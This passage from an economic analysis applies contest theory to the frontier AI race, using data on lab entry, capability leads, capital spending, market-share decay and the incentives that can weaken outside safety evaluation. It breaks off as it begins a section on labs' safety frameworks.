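Competition can lower standards even when nobody is racing. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Car owners want to pass, and a garage that passes them may keep their repair business. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more rivals nearby passed cars more often. The effect of each additional rival shrank but continued up to the sixth.

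Stations with more rivals were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. Competition had less effect on stations whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Competition was not randomly assigned, and places with many stations might have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They found that competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. On older cars, for example, an inspector could measure the exhaust of a cleaner vehicle instead. Estimates from California, Mexico and New York suggest that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that ought to fail.

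Stricter limits may not help much if inspectors can manipulate the results. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The companies that issue bonds pay for their ratings and prefer high ones.

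Emissions inspectors face different incentives from scientists in a race. A biologist who rushes leaves users with a worse structure than they wanted, whereas an inspector who passes a dirty car satisfies the customer at the expense of the people who breathe the exhaust. Inspectors are not competing to finish first, so reducing the rewards for speed would not make their tests stricter.

AI labs can face both pressures. A lab might shorten its testing to release a model before a rival does, or weaken its safeguards to please customers who dislike refusals. It could have the same reason to please customers even if every lab released its models on the same day. A shared limit on speed or a smaller prize for the winner would therefore reduce the pressure to race but could leave the pressure to please customers unchanged.

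The inspection stations are more like outside safety evaluators than like labs. If labs choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that fails a model may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. More evaluators could then make the tests weaker. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators to labs, so that a lab could not switch after a bad result.

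## Observed entry into frontier AI

Contest theory predicts that more labs will enter the AI race when the prize is larger and when it is unclear who leads, that fewer will enter when entry costs more, and that only a few will compete at full intensity. Actual entry since 2022 is only a rough test of these predictions, because the prize, the cost and the uncertainty have all changed at once. The result also depends on what counts as an entrant.

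### Counting the labs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, looked for models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. No developer had released one by the end of 2022. Three (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) had announced one by the end of 2023, eleven by the end of 2024 and twelve by mid-2025. The twelve include the oil company Saudi Aramco, which is not generally considered a frontier lab.

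The count depends heavily on the compute threshold. An earlier Epoch AI dataset contained 81 models above 10²³ operations. The mid-2025 list has only xAI and Anthropic above 10²⁶, although it gives no figures for some of the largest OpenAI and Google models. Any fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass as computing power grows. Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends and expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

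A compute threshold can also miss strong labs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, fell just short of 10²⁵ by Epoch's estimate, yet it scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 of eight months earlier. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, measures results instead. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores give the following counts of developers, based on each one's best released model:

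| Date | Points between the top two companies | Developers within 5 points of the top | Within 10 points | Within 15 points | At least level with the top model of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 5.1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | No data |
| End of 2024 | 7.5 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| End of 2025 | 2.0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Mid-August 2026 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The number of developers within ten points of the top score doubled between the end of 2024 and August 2026, but the number less than a year behind hardly changed. The ten-point count was low at the end of 2024 because OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had just raised the top score sharply. Much of the later increase came from other developers catching up with that jump. The index leaves out ByteDance, and small errors can move a developer across a cutoff. In August 2026, Moonshot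 and Google missed the five-point group by less than half a point.

The total stayed steady, but many of the developers changed. Of the ten within 15 points at the end of 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba were still there in August 2026. Mistral, 01.AI, Stability AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the makers of InternLM had dropped out of the group, and xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Thinking Machines had joined.

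The largest training runs grew about 22-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. In the free-entry model, the number of labs depends on the prize divided by the entry cost. A higher entry cost alone would have reduced the number of labs, but the model predicts a steady number if the prize grew at about the same rate. Nobody has measured the prize well enough to confirm that it did.

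Counting entrants by the money they have raised gives a larger and faster-growing field. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI developers, counts more than 40 new research-led labs that have together raised $40 billion. Besides the frontier labs, it also counts 13 model developers in North America and Europe that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025. Most of this growth has yet to appear in the capability scores.

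### How unclear the lead is

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release. Epoch AI found that no model since then has led for as long as 100 days. It counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

These figures make the race look more open than it was. On the September scores, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times in that period. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led about 80% of the time, and Anthropic and Google were the only other companies to lead.

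By mid-2026 it had become hard to tell which company was ahead. In Epoch's earlier analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. When Epoch recalculated its index in September, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. In November the top score was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Globaia leaves open whether any lab can lead for more than a few weeks.

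Unreleased models also make it harder to tell which lab is ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in early April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led the public index while Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview. Because the index ranked only released models, it could not show whether Anthropic was ahead.

A start-up without a model can have little doubt that it is currently behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

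A new lab may still believe that the ranking will change. This is closer to the races studied by Deng and colleagues, in which no lead lasts, than to a contest between labs that don't know which is stronger. Uncertainty about who currently leads can explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stay in the race, but it explains little of the entry by new labs.

The index scores are only limited evidence that uncertainty attracts entrants. The gap between the top two companies was widest at the end of 2024, when the fewest developers were within ten points of the leader, and narrowest in August 2026, when the most were. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because when one company leaps ahead, the gap widens and other developers fall out of the ten-point range even if nobody has entered or left. Founding dates avoid this problem, but they show no clear pattern. Safe Superintelligence started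 in June 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic were trading the lead, but Thinking Machines started in February 2025, when OpenAI had led for five months.

### Labs built around famous researchers

Forecasters at FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* looked at six new labs with large budgets. The last column gives the median date by which they expect each lab to have one of the world's five best models:

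| Lab | Founder and date | Raised | General-purpose model released | Forecast date for a top-five model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, June 2024 | About $8 billion | None | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, February 2025 | Over $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 | January 2032 |
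| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, late 2025 | $1.1 billion | None | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, August 2026 | $1.2 billion | None | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, late 2025 | About $1 billion | None | June 2039 |

The forecasts are very uncertain, with a range of November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence. FutureSearch also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of these labs matters, so someone who expects slower progress would rate these labs' chances more highly.

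The two labs that have released general-purpose models are some way behind the leaders. Thinking Machines' better model scored 12 points below the top model on the Epoch index in August 2026. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, where the fifth-place score was 54.

Several of these labs hope to win with a different technical approach. Ineffable hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for game-playing AI (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). LeCun thinks language models cannot lead to human-level AI, so AMI Labs is working on systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. FutureSearch infers that investors in such labs expect language models to stop improving. If the investors are right, today's ranking is a poor predictor of who will win, but if language models keep improving, most of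 these labs entered a race they had little chance of winning.

None of the six is spending as heavily as the frontier labs. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have the most computing power of the six at the end of 2028, about 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI is building towards 10 gigawatts. Radical Ventures counts $40 billion raised by all the new labs, about a tenth of what the frontier labs have raised. This fits the prediction that only a few labs will spend heavily.

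New labs can also enter by renting computing power instead of building their own clusters. Reflection pays $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. A lab that rents can leave before it has spent the full price of a cluster, so entry is less risky than in a model with one large unrecoverable cost. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there was also plenty outside the leading labs. Radical Ventures nevertheless thinks that new labs are limited more by the need for guaranteed access to chips over several years than by money.

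Some frontier AI companies also invest in the entrants they are racing. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet among Discovery Loop's investors, and Google has a stake in Ineffable. Contest models usually assume that each rival cares only about its own success, but Alphabet would share in the gains if either lab overtook Google DeepMind, so it has less reason to fear their entry.

### Large companies, China and Europe

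Meta fell out of the leading group and came back. At the end of 2025, its best model in the Epoch index was 22 points behind the leader. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, cut the gap to six points. Meta has since announced more Muse models, including Muse Wonder in October. A company with Meta's income can afford to fall behind and try again, whereas a start-up might run out of money first.

Amazon entered with Nova Pro, which was 13 points behind the leader when it came out in December 2024. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model anyone can download, which is too new to appear in the September scores.

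In November 2023, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a coding model 31 points behind GPT-4. At the end of 2024, a month before its R1 model drew worldwide attention, DeepSeek was within ten points of the leader, and in August 2026 it was seven points behind. Moonshot, also Chinese, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven points behind the leader, and Kimi K3 a year later, five points behind.

The French company Mistral fell further behind, from eight points at the end of 2023 to 20 in August 2026. A shortage of computing power does not fully explain this, because Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about twice as much computing power to train as DeepSeek's much stronger V4 Pro did in 2026.

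### Labs that left

Three well-funded American start-ups gave up their original plans in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March, Amazon hired Adept's founders in June, and Google hired Character.AI's founders in August. All three survived as smaller businesses. Inflection had been one of the first three developers to pass 10²⁵ operations and had raised $1.5 billion, according to the *AI Company Directory*.

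The German company Aleph Alpha also stopped competing to build large models in 2024. The Decoder reports that its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. The Canadian developer Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha in April 2026. The Logic, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Cohere's shareholders will own 90% of the combined company.

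KrASIA reported that two of six leading Chinese start-ups cut back on training new models in 2024 and turned to applications, but it did not name the two. In *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, Osawa described all six as facing a test of survival after DeepSeek's rise. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax passed that test, at least on capability, but Baichuan, 01.AI and Stepfun were not within 15 points of the leader in August 2026.

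Rising costs fit the timing of these companies' departures better than a clearer leader does. Inflection-2 had used about half as much computing power as GPT-4, and by July 2024 Meta had released a model that used almost four times as much as Inflection-2. The American start-ups and Aleph Alpha changed course between March and September 2024, when the lead was passing back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a clearer leader had driven them out, they should have left when one lab was pulling away.

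A third possibility is that these companies had learned that they were behind, even if nobody could tell which of the stronger labs was in the lead. By 2024 Inflection could compare its own model with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The cost of catching up was rising at the same time, so we cannot tell from the record whether that cost or the knowledge of being behind mattered more.

### Other reasons to enter

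Labs may also enter because money is easy to raise. In *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?*, Palazzolo asked why new model makers without a product or revenue kept attracting investment even as cheap models from DeepSeek and others threatened their profits. At the time, Safe Superintelligence, less than a year old, was reportedly in funding talks at a $30 billion valuation. According to Radical Ventures, investors accept that most new labs will fail, since one success could cover the losses on all the others. Founders spending investors' money also lose less than the lab does if it fails, so they may enter races they would avoid if the money were their own.

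The effects of cheap capital and a larger prize on entry are hard to separate, because investors point to the success of OpenAI and Anthropic when they fund new labs. The timing gives some support to the view that a larger prize drew entrants. Venture funding for model developers outside the frontier labs stayed below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024, and most of the increase came once OpenAI and Anthropic had large revenues.

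Governments have helped too. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates all want AI that does not depend on the United States or China, according to Fortune (2026). The British government's Sovereign AI fund has invested in Ineffable. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* presents the two companies' merger as an alternative for public bodies, banks, defence and other regulated customers. Such customers may choose a domestic supplier even if its model is weaker, so a lab can win business without having the best model. Public support does not guarantee that a lab will keep up. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed centre, was within 15 points of the leader at the end of 2023 but no longer was a year later.

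Imitation makes it cheaper to come close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the estimated computing power. DeepSeek may have copied some of its rivals' methods or found better ones of its own, but we can't tell which from the scores. Radical Ventures lists imitation among the main dangers to new labs, because others can catch up before a lab has built a business. Imitation thus lowers both the cost of entry and the value of the prize, and contest theory does not predict which effect is larger.

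Many start-ups are not trying to build the best general model. Dina (2026) reported in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that the OpenAI researcher was in talks in July 2026 to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company with no name or product. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* on another new company, Emulate, which develops simulations of environments. Counting such firms as entrants would exaggerate how many labs are competing for the main prize.

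A specialist that relies on other labs' models can still be affected by the race. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that OpenAI decided to cut off the coding tool Cursor from its models in November 2026 because SpaceXAI was acquiring it.

Other labs may enter because they can expect a buyer if they fail. Radical Ventures treats a takeover, or a deal in which a larger company hires the team, as the usual outcome for a new lab. Even a modest sale price can make entry worthwhile. In the earlier two-lab example, with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 10, a lab that knew it was behind expected to gain only 6.25 from competing, so it stayed out. If the losing lab could sell itself for 4, the same lab would break even, because it would be sure of 4 and could expect to gain another 6 from competing for the remaining 96. At any higher sale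 price, it would enter even though it knew it was behind. But Radical Ventures warns that there are few potential buyers and their number is shrinking, so labs entering now may find it harder to sell themselves than those that left in 2024.

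## Observed spending and capital flows

Contest theory predicts that when entry is open and rivals are closely matched, their total spending will approach the value of the prize. It also predicts that close rivals will match each other's spending, and that spending will fall when one takes a clear lead. AI companies are spending heavily, but nobody can observe the value of the prize directly, and much of the money buys capacity to serve paying customers.

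### Nearly a trillion dollars in one year

The market research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine cloud companies to total $957 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. That is 106% more than in 2025, and TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

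Forecasters have underestimated how fast capital spending would grow. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast about $520 billion in 2026 for eight companies. By May 2026, the forecast was $830 billion for those eight plus ByteDance, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026).

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the plans of the four largest American spenders for 2026, in billions of dollars:

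| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

These four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Late deliveries by other companies caused Microsoft's small cut in October, so it is not a sign that Microsoft wanted to slow down.

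### How much of the rise is higher prices

Rising prices make spending a poor measure of contest effort. The nine companies' spending will roughly double in 2026, but TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by only 32%, according to EconoTimes. New servers are more powerful, so effort is probably growing by more than 32%, though by less than spending. TrendForce raised its latest spending forecast partly because of more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers, which count as spending this year but add computing power only later.

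Memory chips account for much of the price increase. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server memory will rise by about 270% in 2026, after rising 64% in the second half of 2025. Memory would then make up 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The accompanying forecast is for total spending to rise by half in 2027, which would mean that spending on everything except memory falls by about 9%.

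Higher computing prices should not raise total spending in a simple contest. Five equal labs in a Tullock contest with r = 1 together spend 80% of the prize whatever computing power costs, so if the price doubles, each lab buys half as much. The cloud companies are willing to spend far more, which suggests that they expect a larger prize than before or have customers to supply.

The companies' bidding for a limited supply of memory also helps push prices up. The extra money becomes profit for the memory makers. The cloud companies cannot recover it, so it counts towards rent dissipation, but it is a transfer to another industry and uses up no additional labour or materials.

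### What prize would justify the spending

If the $957 billion were all spent on the race, the theory would imply a value for the prize. Five equal rivals who spend 80% of a prize must be competing for 957/0.8, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The forecast for 2027 would imply almost $1.9 trillion. The answer changes a good deal with the assumed contest:

| Contest | Share of the prize spent | Annual prize implied by $957 billion |
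|---|---|---|
| Five equal labs, r = 0.5 | 40% | $2.4 trillion |
| Two equal labs, r = 1 | 50% | $1.9 trillion |
| Five equal labs, r = 1 | 80% | $1.2 trillion |
| Five equal labs, r = 1.25 | 100% | $0.96 trillion |
| Five equal labs, r = 1, overspending by 72% as in the median laboratory contest | 138% | $0.7 trillion |

This calculation assumes the theory is right, so it can't also test the theory. A test would need a separate estimate of the prize, and current revenue is a poor guide to it. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A prize of $1.2 trillion a year would be 24 times as much.

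The $1.2 trillion also overstates the prize in the AI race, because much of the capacity serves paying customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit was $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). In July it had contracts for another $514 billion of business and expected to earn more than half of that within two years (Outlook Business, *Google Parent Alphabet Doubles Down on AI*). A company with such orders would build data centres even if it had no rivals. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand for AI alongside huge spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

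Gan's baseline assigns half of computing power to capability research. If only half of the spending is likewise contest effort, the implied prize falls to about $600 billion a year. If the share is a tenth, the prize is $120 billion. No company publishes the true share, and it is hard to work out from cloud revenue because some of the customers are AI labs. For example, Anthropic rents Google's chips, so part of Google's cloud revenue is Anthropic's spending on the race.

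Dividing a year's purchases by 80% also treats all of that equipment as used up within the year, although a chip bought in 2026 will still be useful in later years, when it may help to win a later prize. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, the accounting charge for assets wearing out or becoming obsolete.

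But the total also leaves out some AI spending. The nine companies do not include SpaceX, which owns xAI, or specialist data-centre firms such as CoreWeave, and capital spending excludes researchers' pay.

Share prices also provide evidence about rent dissipation. If labs were expected to spend the whole prize, investors would value a lab at little more than the money already put into it. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. That is more than four times the roughly $400 billion that, by Radical Ventures' count, all the frontier labs combined had raised. Investors evidently expect Anthropic to keep a large part of the prize, though they may be wrong. It could do so if it has an advantage that its rivals cannot compete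 away, or if it has been lucky so far and other labs' investors will bear the losses.

### Borrowing to stay in the race

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, but Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. Rijo reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no stock. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

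S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest cloud companies will have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and describes a growing role for debt, leases and guarantees. Moody's analysts warned in July that spending plans could threaten the credit quality of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

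The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

OpenAI depends even more on outside money. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A loss is normal for a contestant that has paid its costs and not yet won, so this one does not show that OpenAI is spending too much. But it means that OpenAI can stay in the race only while investors are willing to fund it.

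Most contest models assume that every lab can afford its optimal level of spending. But investors and lenders limit what labs can spend, and their attitude can change quickly. Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% after it announced higher spending in April, but fell by more than 7% after it did so again in July, despite record profits (Fortune, 2026). At the end of October, fears about AI spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, by $1 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). If labs spend less in 2027, it may be because borrowing has become more expensive, even if no lab has taken a clear lead.

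Long contracts can keep spending high after a company has changed its mind. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Microsoft may have more freedom to change course, since about two-thirds of its capital spending goes on short-lived assets (Axios, 2026, *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*). It could reduce its capacity within a few years by not replacing those assets.

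### Do rivals match each other?

The companies' spending plans have moved together. Between January and July 2026, Amazon raised its planned spending by 10%, and Alphabet and Meta raised the midpoints of their planned ranges by 11% and 10%. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced increases on the same evening in April, but companies report their quarterly results at about the same time, so the shared date is no evidence that any of them was responding to the others.

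The companies also faced the same rise in costs. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, which raised Meta's forecast too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. All of them had strong demand from customers. Either higher costs or strong demand would make their budgets rise together, even without rivalry.

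In a simple Tullock contest, a lab should often cut its spending when its rivals raise theirs. With r = 1, a lab whose rivals together spend Y on a prize of V does best to spend √(VY) − Y. For a prize of 100, five equal labs each spend 16, so each faces rivals who spend 64. If the other four raised their total to 74, the fifth lab's best reply would be to cut its own spending to 12. Matching rivals' spending makes more sense in a highly decisive contest. If one cloud company did raise its budget because another had, that would suggest that its managers think the race is decisive, or that they enjoy winning, as many participants in laboratory contests do.

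At the start of 2026, analysts expected Apple's capital spending to stay comparatively low (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*), although the company could afford to spend as much as the others. Apple is also not a leading developer of AI models. This resembles the prediction that some potential rivals stay out while those that enter spend heavily, but Apple may need fewer data centres because it has no large cloud business.

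Meta's case fits poorly with the prediction that a clear lead reduces spending. Meta was far behind the leader at the end of 2025, but rather than cut back as a discouraged company would, it planned in January to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), each of the four companies expected to spend about as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined, or more. By April Meta had closed most of the gap. Its persistence fits the models in which no lead lasts. Meta can also use the same chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, so it would lose less of its investment if it lost the AI race.

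Spending across the industry grew faster as the race became closer. The gap between the top two companies on the Epoch index narrowed in both 2025 and 2026. TrendForce estimates that capital spending by eight companies grew by 61% in 2025, and expects spending by nine companies to grow by 106% in 2026. This is the direction the theory predicts, but two years are very little evidence, and much of the faster growth in 2026 comes from higher prices.

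### A test case: DeepSeek's R1

A better test would use sudden news about the size of the gap, such as DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model that anyone could download, and it came close to the best American models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that DeepSeek charged about a tenth of what its established rivals did.

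Investors reacted as if the news would reduce spending. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion. If a good model needed fewer chips than people had thought, companies might buy fewer.

The companies did not cut their plans after the release. Less than three weeks later, in early February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend about $325 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg column that Zhang and colleagues cite. That was 30% more than the roughly $250 billion that Fitzgerald's figures imply they spent in 2024. They ended up spending $410 billion. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and by October 2025 was planning to spend $91 billion to $93 billion that year, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025).

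This looks like what a race model would predict, because level rivals spend the most. It is weak evidence, however, for several reasons:

- Some of the plans were older than the news. Microsoft had announced that it would spend about $80 billion in its financial year before R1 came out.
- The labs may have been less surprised than investors, since DeepSeek was already among the closest followers at the end of 2024.
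- R1 carried more than one piece of news. It showed that the gap was small, which should raise spending, but also that imitation was cheap, which should make the prize smaller.
- Demand for AI grew quickly during the year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained the higher budget as an investment to meet customers' needs, and memory prices began to climb in the second half.

R1 therefore did not cause the collapse in spending that investors seemed to expect when Nvidia's shares fell. Nobody can say whether it made the companies spend more, because what they would have spent without it is unknown.

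The established labs did not respond with a price war either. Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices barely moved in the eight weeks after the release. Labs in this market compete mostly by releasing new models.

### How fast a lead in the market disappears

Zhang and colleagues measured how long customers stay with an AI model. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every company and switch between them by changing one line of code. The data run from February 2024 to October 2026 and cover 358 model versions from 41 companies. A version's capability is fixed on the day of its release, so any loss of customers comes from changes outside the model.

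The typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, three-quarters within twenty weeks and about 96% within a year. Its revenue in dollars fell by only about 8%, because total revenue on the marketplace, OpenRouter, grew twelvefold over the same period. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If its total revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the typical model's revenue in dollars would have fallen by between 67% and 78%.

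Zhang and colleagues measured which alternatives took share from models that were at least six months old and had not changed their price. Because such a model is neither improving nor getting cheaper, a fall in its share shows how much more attractive the alternatives have become. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Newer models from the same company took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one company, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it.

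The estimate for rivals stays between 76% and 90% when the minimum age of the comparison models is set anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% when it is set at a year. The 53% figure is less reliable because few models that old existed in the early part of the data.

Models lose share fastest where capability matters most. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Programming makes up about half of the use that OpenRouter classifies, so it dominates the overall result. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

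A company keeps its position longer than any one of its models does, because its data, methods and staff carry over to the next model. When a release puts a company ahead of the other leading developers, its lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year. This is slower than a single model loses its position, but still fast enough to support the view that no lead lasts. In the work of Deng and colleagues, that is the condition under which rivals spend nearly the whole prize.

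By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the same estimates suggest that a typical leading company would lose about 87% of its market share in a year if it stopped releasing models while its rivals continued. If all the leading companies with closed models stopped together, each would still lose about 41%, because customers would move to open models, which anyone can download and which would keep improving. An agreement to stop would therefore prevent much of the loss, but a large loss would remain if the agreement left out the makers of open models. These figures come from a model of demand among customers who can easily switch, and no leading lab has tested them by pausing.

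### Too much investment or too little

If models lose their value so quickly, much of the money spent on them only replaces what competitors have made obsolete, which contest theorists would call rent dissipation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of annual spending on model versions goes to such replacement. A model that cost $1 billion to train would need to be earning at a rate of roughly $3 billion a year within about a month of its launch to repay that cost.

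Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI companies invest too little. They compare two effects that a company ignores when it decides how much to improve its models. One is the profit it takes from rivals, which is a gain to the company but not to society. The other is the benefit to customers that the company cannot charge for. A company invests too much if the first effect is larger and too little if the second is. Under their assumptions about demand and pricing, the ratio of the first to the second is

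(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s),

where s is the company's share of the market and s₀ is the share of free and minor models. With three leading companies at 27% each and 19% for the rest, the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. For every $100 of benefit that customers get without paying for it, rivals lose $74 of profit. The difference comes from customers who switch from a free or minor model to a better one, since no leading company loses profit when they do. Other estimates of how strongly customers respond to prices give ratios between 0.15 and 0.89, all below 1.

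In Tullock's model, lobbyists compete for a fixed prize and their effort produces nothing that anyone else wants, so whatever they spend is a loss to society. AI labs' spending, by contrast, produces better models. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70% a year, almost entirely because new models arrive. The labs could therefore spend nearly as much as the prize is worth and make little profit, while their customers gain a great deal.

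The two views agree about the labs' own interests. Zhang and colleagues also simulated companies that choose when to release models and respond to each other's releases. A cartel that counted only the companies' profits would release models less often than the competing companies do, while a planner who also counted the customers' benefit would release them more often.

The ratio of 0.74 applies when one company invests a little more and its rivals carry on as planned, but in a race the rivals may speed up in reply. In this simulation the companies could reply, and the conclusion still held, though the simulation has a stable solution only for some levels of release cost.

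Neither calculation includes accidents or misuse. Suppose an improvement gives customers $100 of benefit that they do not pay for and costs rivals $74 of profit. Everyone outside the company is then $26 better off in total. If the improvement also causes them more than $26 of expected harm, the company is investing too much. Across the other estimates, this threshold lies between $11 and $85. The expected harm from Gan's racing labs, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, would be far above it. Spending figures alone cannot show whether the race is too fast, because that also depends on how dangerous the models are and how much effort the labs put into safety.

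## Observed safety effort at AI labs

The race models predict that labs take less care when their rivals are close, that labs that are behind give up more safety than leaders do, and that each lab would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. These predictions are harder to check than predictions about spending, because company accounts do not list safety effort. Outsiders can see only what labs promise, which reports they publish and how their released AI models behave.

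### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading labs have published frameworks that specify which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all let their competitors' conduct affect what they require of themselves.

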